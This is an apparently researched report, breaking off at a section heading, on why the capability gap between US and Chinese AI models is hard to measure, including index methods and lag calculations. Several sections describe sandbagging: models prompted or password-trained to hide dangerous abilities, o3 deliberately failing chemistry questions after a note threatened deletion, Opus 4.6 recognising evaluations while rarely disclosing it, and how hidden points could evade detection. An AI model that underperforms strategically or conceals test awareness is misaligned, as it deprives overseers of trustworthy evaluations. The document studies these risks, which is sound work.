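# Comparing the capabilities of AI models across countries when developers may underperform on tests

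## Why the gap between rival countries' AI models is hard to measure

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, when connected to software tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest ones. Governments, researchers and the companies want to know how far one country's frontier (its most capable models at a given date) is ahead of another's. The answer affects export controls (legal limits on selling chips, software or know-how abroad), the agreements that rivals could sign, and how much the leading country can slow down without being overtaken. People usually express this gap as a difference in test scores or as a lag, the time between one country reaching a level of capability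 and another reaching it.

Published estimates of the gap disagree. SPAR (2026), a research programme that tracks the US–Chinese gap, found that its size varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared a US government report that the gap was widening with an independent index that showed it roughly constant, and remarked that the government's testing centre probably had its own political agenda. Results on a single index can also shift when its method changes. When the ranking company Artificial Analysis changed its method in autumn 2026, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it had added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

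Better tests would remove some of the uncertainty about the gap. But most comparisons also assume that every developer wants a high score, which is false when a developer benefits from looking weaker, however good the test is.

### Benchmarks, scores and capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a standard way so that people can compare systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence for governments, lists hard multiple-choice questions, software engineering problems and work tasks in simulated offices among the common kinds of benchmark. If a model completes, say, 70% of the tasks, readers take that score as a measure of what the model can do.

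That last step is an inference. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one such theory from philosophy, that a system can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). For practical purposes, capability means what a model can do when people run and prompt it as well as they reasonably can, while a score is what it did on one test with one set-up.

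Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. Evaluators do this with tools, better prompts, further training, or a larger token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during a task). These changes can greatly improve results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model first exploited 5% of them. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that provides a model's tools and organises its steps. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts.

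*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites similar work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, which found that changes in elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than changes of model version. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions only describes a testing configuration. In a comparison between countries, an evaluator who knows the home country's models well and runs the foreign ones with default settings may measure little except that difference in care. The error can also occur without bias. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists ordinary obstacles such as policy refusals, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots) and infrastructure failures. A person can clear these by hand in a few trials, but not across hundreds of tasks, so they count as model failures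 in the score.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores, because test questions or near copies of them were in the model's training data and it can reproduce remembered answers. Bengio and colleagues note that most developers neither track nor disclose it. One remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose questions the test's owners keep from developers and the public. Another is to write new tasks for each test. A reader of the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) suggested waiting for a fresh batch of unsolved mathematics problems and giving it to several models at once, since each problem is useful only until its solution may have reached the training data. A clean comparison tests several models on the same unseen tasks under the same conditions, with the tasks chosen before anyone knows the results.

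Using new, secret test questions helps prevent developers from inflating their models' scores, but does very little to stop them from deliberately lowering scores, because a model can answer a question wrong without having seen it in advance.

### Reasons to look strong and reasons to look weak

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models look strong, since doing so attracts customers and investors and brings prestige. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek upended global stock markets in January 2025. It also reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, fell from third in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. A high ranking can last only weeks, and both Chinese and American companies have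 every reason to publish their most flattering results at launch.

Chinese companies have also built their reputations by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download, run and train further. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights won these companies trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition, but reduced their revenue.

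Developers have a reason to look weak wherever a rule penalizes demonstrated capability. On 16 October 2026, for example, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of the core technology of models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures that include performance. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a computing-power threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer who wants foreign customers could therefore benefit from ranking just outside the top ten.

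The incentive to score low would apply only to smaller models that perform above their size, because a model with 2 trillion parameters meets the size threshold whatever it scores. The draft also excludes open-source technology already in the public domain and offers streamlined licensing for other open-source exports, so firms that publish their weights have less reason to score low. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, although ChinaTalk notes that a duty to register such exports took effect immediately.

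American developers face similar disadvantages when their models show strong capabilities. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using some of its strongest models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh (*Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*). *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists the EU's AI Act among the frameworks under which high demonstrated capability can bring extra scrutiny, and warns that a model that suppressed its abilities could escape mandatory evaluations or limits on deployment. The leading US companies also have safety policies that require stronger safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, so a low score on a test of a skill such as hacking can save a company time and money.

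Governments also have reasons to make the gap look wider or narrower than it is. A trailing government may want to appear close behind, to show that foreign controls have failed, or far behind, so that the leader sees no need to tighten them. The leading government may advertise its lead for prestige, or play it down to avoid alarming its rival into speeding up. Officials can also slant their estimates of the other side, since a wide gap suggests that existing controls work, while a narrow one supports a request for stricter controls or more money. If two rivals signed a treaty capping capability, each would want to appear to be under the cap. These motives follow from each side's position and are not evidence that either government has acted on them. Pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, would strengthen these motives if the permitted speed depended on the measured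 lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

The same developer can want its model to look strong at coding and weak at cyberattacks. A single overall score would hardly show the difference.

### When the developer hides ability, and when the model does

The conference paper *AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". The word "strategic" excludes under-elicitation, where a model does badly because an evaluator prompted it clumsily, although both may produce the same score.

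A developer can make a model underperform through a hidden instruction or through training. *AI Sandbagging* describes experiments in which researchers prompted leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous capability while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. These models also underperformed on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that the researchers had kept out of that training. The researchers could also steer models towards a chosen score. A developer trying to stay under a threshold, whether in the Chinese draft or any other rule, would need a score somewhat below it and normal results on other tests.

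A model can also underperform without its developer telling it to. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model chemistry questions, along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. The testers planted the motive, so the result shows that this behaviour can occur but not how often it does. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the behaviour more worrying. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

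The two cases have different consequences for a comparison between countries. A developer who arranges a low score knows the model's true level, and perhaps its government does too. An inspector with legal powers could in principle find the instruction, the training data or an honest internal test result. When the model holds back by itself, the developer may be as mistaken as everyone else, in which case even an honest declaration to a rival would be wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether outsiders can spot either kind of underperformance by having one team build such models and another try to detect them.

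Some low scores are accurate because developers deliberately weakened their models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities after the ministries' proposal, and that Tencent had cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release. If the ability is really gone, a low cyber score for Hy4 is correct, but it doesn't show the limit of what Tencent can build. Similarly, a comparison restricted to public models would have left out Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic offered only to selected organisations for defensive work.

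### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, provided the success was genuine and the answer hadn't leaked. Barnett and Thiergart call such demonstrated abilities a lower bound. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, or the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt, too small a token budget or poor tools. A failure therefore supports an upper bound, a level the model does not exceed, only if the evaluator did a good job of drawing out the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether this was the case.

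They allow a partial exception when the concern is human misuse. The evaluator then needs to know only what people can get a model to do, so an evaluator who is better at drawing out its capabilities than every likely attacker can set a usable upper limit on what those attackers could achieve. It is hard to be better at this than a rival state with its own specialists and its own copy of the weights.

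Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical account of why a model can hide a capability but cannot fake one under exhaustive testing. The theory describes both the evaluator and the model by which inputs each can tell apart. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and some finer ones, can ignore the finer ones and answer as a cruder system would. But a model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to answer both in the same way, so an evaluator who can tell them apart will expose the limitation by trying both. Mahran concludes that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, and that any claim that a model lacks a capability, if based on behaviour alone, assumes the model's cooperation.

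The theorem shows what is possible in principle. It concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence, and it assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives. Exact imitation also seems difficult in practice. *AI Sandbagging* reports only mediocre success at making a model reproduce a weaker model's answers. An evaluator may well catch a careless imitation, but even when the evaluator catches nothing, a low score does not establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

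These bounds determine what anyone can say about a lead. Let the true capability of country A's best model lie between L_A and U_A on some scale, and that of country B's best model between L_B and U_B. The lead of A over B is smallest when A sits at its minimum and B at its maximum, and largest in the opposite case:

L_A − U_B ≤ lead of A over B ≤ U_A − L_B

Suppose that on an invented index, A's capability lies between 160 and 165 points and B's between 150 and 162. A's lead over B could then be anywhere from −2 points (160 − 162) to 15 points (165 − 150), so the data do not show which is ahead. This range is 17 points wide, the sum of the widths of the ranges for A (5) and B (12), so measuring only A more precisely cannot narrow it below 12 points.

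If successful tests show only that A's capability is at least 160 and B's is at least 150, they don't establish which is ahead or by how much, though a headline would probably report that A leads by 10. To claim that A leads by at least some amount, one needs a minimum for A and a maximum for B, and the maximum requires good evidence of what B *cannot* do.

B could be ahead even though the ranges barely overlap. If each true value were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the other, the probability that B is ahead would be 1 in 30. But that calculation treats the errors as accidental, whereas a developer who hides ability chooses where in the range its model's true value falls, and would choose the top. Worse, the hiding may lead the evaluator to set the range wrongly. If B's failures look convincing and the evaluator puts B's maximum at 152, A's calculated lead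 becomes 8 to 15 points and A appears safely ahead, though B's true value may be 162. Contamination can also make A's minimum too high. If leaked questions inflated A's successes and its real minimum is 156, A's smallest possible lead drops from −2 to −6.

It has become harder to establish the most a model can do, even when its developer tries its best on tests. When many models score near the top of a benchmark, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of their abilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, written by someone at METR in a personal capacity, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, because too few tasks in the set were beyond the model. That interval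 covers only statistical error and does not account for any ability a developer might conceal.

### What an evaluator's access allows

How far an evaluator can narrow these ranges depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts pre-release access by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals and do some further training, and white-box access gives them full access to the model. A slightly different ranking is more useful for comparisons between countries, because the evaluator may have no relationship with the developer or may be an opponent.

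| Access | What the evaluator can do | What follows for the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Study the developer's claims, its published research and outside signs such as its computing resources | No tested minimum; any maximum rests on an argument about resources |
| Public interface | Run tasks as an ordinary customer, with safety filters on and limits on the number of queries | A real minimum, but a poor maximum, since filters and refusals also cause failures |
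| Privileged interface | Switch filters off, use versions without refusal training, read the model's raw reasoning, see the probabilities behind its answers, perhaps train it further | A higher minimum and a better maximum, if the developer supplies the right model |
| Weights | Run the model on the evaluator's own computers, train it freely, inspect and alter its internal workings | The best-supported minimum and maximum, for that model only |

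Seeing a model's raw reasoning helps an evaluator tell a refusal from an inability. Charnock and colleagues expect further training on the evaluator's own data to give a more reliable upper bound on the model's abilities, because it can bring out abilities that prompting misses. They also cite work in which tampering with a model's internals exposed capabilities that its answers had not shown at all. When an evaluator tests a rival's model through the developer's interface, the developer can see the questions, may recognise the customer and could send the queries to a weaker model. An evaluator who holds the weights can rule out all three.

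Even with access to a model's weights, evaluators cannot be certain what it can do. Training a model to reveal an ability requires examples of that ability, and Barnett and Thiergart observe that nobody has examples of skills beyond what humans can do. Time is also limited. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues consider that enough to find obvious problems but too short to build new tests or repeat failed ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes access as often limited to a black-box interface and dependent on the developer's discretion.

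American laboratories can study Chinese models more closely than Chinese laboratories can study American ones, because many leading Chinese models have open weights. An American laboratory can download these models and test them with the access described in the bottom row of the table, without asking permission. A Chinese laboratory that wants to study a closed American model has only the public interface, if it can get that. This may be changing, since Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without weights. In both countries, the most capable model may also be one that a company uses only internally. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about such systems. A foreign evaluator has only the access described in the top row for these systems, whatever else the company has published.

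## Epoch AI's index and the conversion of scores into months

Expressing the gap between two countries in months requires a scale that covers several years of models. A single benchmark rarely covers that period, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

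On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. Google DeepMind, whose own models appear in the index, paid for the work. The method resembles item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same table of results. Here the AI models are the test-takers, and whole benchmarks take the place of single questions. The formula is:

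score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, between 0% and 100%.
- C_m is the model's capability, a single number.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability rises. It depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

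A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Suppose that an older model, P, has taken an easy test and a medium one, while a newer model, Q, has taken the medium test and a hard one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every slope is 1 and the medium test's difficulty is 0. P scores 50% on the medium test, so its capability is 0. Q scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. Q scores 27% on the hard test, which is σ(−1), so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The formula predicts that P would score about 5% on the hard test, which it never took.

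The comparison between P and Q depends entirely on the one test they share, so an error in that score also affects other estimates. If Q had deliberately scored only 73% on the medium test, its estimated capability would be 1 instead of 2. The hard test's estimated difficulty would also drop from 3 to 2, and P's predicted score on it would rise from 5% to 12%.

Epoch's data contain many more links than this. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings of a model with a benchmark, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up and took scores on the others from outside sources. Those sources generally did not use the same scaffolding for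 every model, so some of the measured differences between models may come from differences in elicitation.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI stretches and shifts these numbers to make them easier to read, giving the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150. One of the original units is therefore worth about 24 ECI points.

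Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can really capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. They warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most results lie on the flat part of the curve.

### From points to months

Converting a gap in points into a lag requires a rate of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out within ten days of each other in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.03 on the ECI and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.60, a gap of 7.43 points. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, the lag is:

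7.43 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 5.9 months

The estimated lag depends somewhat on the rate of progress used. Epoch AI's later estimate is 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, the lag is 6.4 months. The 95% confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate comes to between 11 and 16 points a year, or a lag of 5.6 to 8.3 months. Epoch's estimate for models without this kind of reasoning is 6 points a year, which would make the lag 15 months.

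The uncertainty in the scores matters more. Epoch publishes an interval around each score, labeled as 90% in a later table. The interval for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 148.77 to 157.16, and the one for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 140.97 to 147.18. The table below gives the smallest and largest gaps these intervals allow for three pairs of models, counting 15 points as one year.

| Pair | Central estimate | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
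|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.4 points, 5.9 months | 1.6 points, 1.3 months | 16.2 points, 13.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 8.7 points, 7.0 months | −1.7 points, −1.4 months | 19.6 points, 15.6 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 8.7 points, 7.0 months | 3.1 points, 2.5 months | 17.4 points, 14.0 months |

The lag of "about six months" could therefore be anywhere from one month to 13. These extremes are unlikely, since both scores would have to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. If the two errors were independent, combining them in the usual way would give a range of roughly 2.6 to 11 months. They are not fully independent, because both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty. But even the narrower range is too wide to support a policy that depends on whether the lag is four months or eight.

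Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest American score in Epoch's comparison, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest Chinese score. Their intervals do not rule out a Chinese lead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, another Alibaba model, scored only 0.02 points less than Qwen3-Max, but its interval is much narrower, so comparing it with Gemini 3 Pro instead does rule out a Chinese lead.

One can also measure a lag without using a rate of progress, by looking up when the leader first reached the follower's level. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass 145 points, in April 2025. Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed the same mark in late July, just over three months later. The best Chinese score then barely moved for the rest of the year, while the American frontier rose to 154. By mid-December, the best Chinese model was still at a level the United States had passed eight months earlier. Both lags are correct, but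 the first was measured on the day China caught up with o3 and the second after months of almost no improvement in the best Chinese score. The three-month lag is slightly below Epoch's published minimum of four months, so Epoch probably matches models or dates by a different rule.

The two methods can disagree. Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. The results can differ because a strong new model widens the gap in points on the day of its release, but does not change the date on which the leader passed the follower's level. The dates better indicate how long a follower has taken to catch up so far, while the gap in points shows how far it still has to go. Neither predicts how long that will take, since the follower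 may not improve at the leader's past pace.

A gap in points can also be expressed as a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's estimates of this length and found a close relationship (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their formula, the 7.43-point gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 corresponds to about a threefold difference in task length.

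### The six to seven months for GLM-5.3

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model on it, and its score matched the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware described the finding more broadly in November 2026, reporting that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

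The figure therefore describes one skill, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons often involve the same companies, but Alibaba's Qwen 4 is closed, and a stronger closed Chinese model would not change Barry's result. Tom's Hardware's headline figure of "up to nine months" is a projection that depends on whether American companies prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

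The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a longer attack, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, with the longer lag on cyber ranges.

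### Percentages, index points and lags

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a much smaller gap of "around 3 percent", which it credited to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial information company. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores behind that figure. On LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score.

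This percentage doesn't measure a gap in time, and its size depends on what the difference in scores is divided by. If LiveBench's maximum is 100, DeepSeek's model fell short by 18.9 points and Anthropic's by 16.6, so the same difference could equally be described as a 14% larger shortfall for DeepSeek. Small differences between high scores can also reflect large differences in capability. In Epoch's formula, with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 52% requires 0.08 more units of capability, but raising it from 95% to 97% requires 0.53, more than six times as much.

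Percentage gaps on the ECI are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 5% of the American model's score on the ECI, but about 11% on Ho and colleagues' original scale, which sets its zero at WinoGrande.

Bloomberg Intelligence's series is at least comparable over time, provided that LiveBench's questions remain equally hard. It showed a gap of about 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, and Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports 6% for June. This is good evidence that the best Chinese model has been catching up on that benchmark, but weaker evidence about the two countries' wider industries, since only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

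China Daily's article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March, well before the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence had fallen to 9%. The two percentages evidently come from different scales. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. Inc. Russia cited the 3% alongside a US government estimate that another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

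Reports on GLM-5.2 describe its position in different ways. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* described Anthropic's Fable 5 as about 17% "cleverer" than GLM-5.2 on average across benchmarks, but also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind, because a comparable Western model had appeared in February. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. These statements are consistent because the 17% compares GLM-5.2 with the best model of June, whereas the lags are based on older models of about the same strength.

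Hindustan Times also reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Tveit Ihle suggested that Chinese laboratories might be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to. Replacing public questions with private ones can therefore, alone, widen the gap that an index shows.

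Artificial Analysis made such a change in autumn 2026. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted combination of nine benchmarks, and its points are unrelated to those of the ECI. In September, Artificial Analysis increased the weight of tests with private questions or held-out answers to prevent gaming. Version 5, released on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), raised their weight to 60%, the first time they made up most of the index. With version 5, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

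Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reported that among models already available to download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3's score had nearly halved because the tests changed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that it had scored 60 on an older version of the index in August, only three points behind Claude Opus 5.

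Contamination may explain part of that drop, but version 5 also changed the kinds of task and their weights. FrontierCode 2.0, a new test of whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes, counts for 15% of the index. At that weight, a lead of 20 percentage points on the test would add 3 points to the overall gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although Argon was 18 points ahead on the whole index.

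By November the gap between the top model and the top Chinese model had grown again, to 18 points. Tom's Hardware reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* confirms the 65. This time the gap grew mostly because of a new American model, which raised the top score by seven points in a few weeks while Kimi's rose by one.

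The 18-point gap is 28% of the leader's score, nine times Bloomberg Intelligence's figure from the month before. Dividing the 18 points by the ECI's 15 points a year to get a lag of 14 months would be a mistake, because the two indices use different units. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5, with one continuous scale for tracking progress over time.

### What three hidden points would do

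Epoch's formula has no term for effort. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark, the method treats its capability as equal to the benchmark's difficulty, whether or not the model did its best. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that DeepSeek had held back V3.2 on its tests and so lowered its ECI score by three points. At 15 points a year, the hidden points would add this much to the apparent lag:

3 ÷ 15 × 12 = 2.4 months

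The true score would be 147.6 instead of 144.6, and the true lag behind GPT-5.2 Pro would be 3.5 months instead of 5.9. Deliberate underperformance would account for 40% of the apparent lag. The true score would also be just above 147.18, the top of Epoch's published interval, which does not account for hidden ability.

Hiding three ECI points, or about 0.13 units on the original scale, might take only modest changes to the scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that could score 50% would need to score 47%. With a slope of 4, it would need to score about 38%, so the same deception is easier to notice on steeper benchmarks.

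Someone looking for such behaviour could compare each of a model's scores with the score that the formula predicts. If a developer had lowered only the cybersecurity results, those scores would be lower than predicted and the rest would be close to the predictions. But scores can also be uneven when a developer hides nothing. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code. A low cybersecurity score could therefore mean either that a developer had hidden the skill or that it had never worked on it.

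If the developer lowered every score by the amount that a slightly weaker model would lose, this check would find nothing, because a lower capability estimate would fit the results perfectly. Imitating a weaker model exactly is hard, but the developer would not need to. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.71, so ordinary variation is large enough to hide some inconsistency.

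A longer record of scores would not necessarily reveal underperformance. A developer that hid three points in every release would appear to improve at the normal rate, but always 2.4 months late. If the leading country's developers also hid three points in every release, the measured lag between the countries would be correct even though both countries' scores were too low.

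## Developers' own scores checked against fresh tests

Developers themselves report many of the scores behind an index. They had reported 177 of the 353 scores that the researcher Sam Donahue took from Epoch AI's benchmark database in March 2026. Donahue checked developers' scores against other people's results on the same questions. Another researcher, Gavin Leech, compared models' results on old questions with their results on newer ones. Neither check is an official evaluation.

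### The same questions with a different tester

In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) looked for cases where a developer and an independent tester had run the same model on the same benchmark. The independent scores came mainly from Artificial Analysis, and the developers' scores from LLM Stats, a site that collects them from papers and announcements. For example, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 83.7% for its MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%.

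Across 194 comparable pairs, Donahue found that developers' own scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than those from fresh tests. SPAR, which hosted the project, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55. To compare countries, Donahue used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the differences and checks whether one country's tend to be larger. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if developers in both countries overstated equally, chance would produce a gap between the countries at least this large 13% of the time. The project's front page gives 0.29, with slightly different counts of models. Both values are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

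This does not show that the two countries' developers overstate equally. The interval extends 1.52 points on either side of the average, so the standard error is 1.52 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.78 points. If the pairs are independent, a single excess then has a standard deviation of about 0.78 × √194 ≈ 11 points. Even if half the pairs were Chinese, the two countries' averages would have to differ by about 3 points for the difference to be significant in a simple test. Only 2.3 points separated the best American and Chinese models on LiveBench, so a difference in overstatement too small for Donahue to detect could still change which country appears to be ahead.

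The matching was also imperfect. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched different names for the same model or benchmark, and classified whether the two testers had used the same method when the records were unclear. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data. LLM Stats alone supplied 2,315 scores, so more than 90% of developers' claims had no usable counterpart, and the models that outsiders test may not be typical. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. The outlier rule set aside any excess more than three standard deviations from a benchmark's average, which removes data-entry errors but would also remove the largest exaggerations.

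Epoch AI found much less inflation when it compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for one model from each of eight developers. DeepSeek R1's published score was 71.5% against Epoch's 71.7%, and Qwen 3's was 71.1% against 70.7%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could have missed a five-point excess in a single model. The published scores averaged only 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, so inflation averaging five points is unlikely on this benchmark. GPQA Diamond is a simple multiple-choice test that gives developers little freedom in how they run it, so the excess Donahue found may come mostly from benchmarks that give them more.

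Donahue also estimated the gap between the countries' best models in February 2026. It was 6.8% on Artificial Analysis's index, 3% to 5% on Epoch's, and 1.4% on an index that Donahue built from independent scores only. Donahue attributes the smallest figure to excluding developers' inflated scores. That explanation is doubtful, because Artificial Analysis also tests models itself, yet its index showed the largest gap. The indices use different benchmarks and scales, which could easily explain the different results.

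### Last year's exam and this year's

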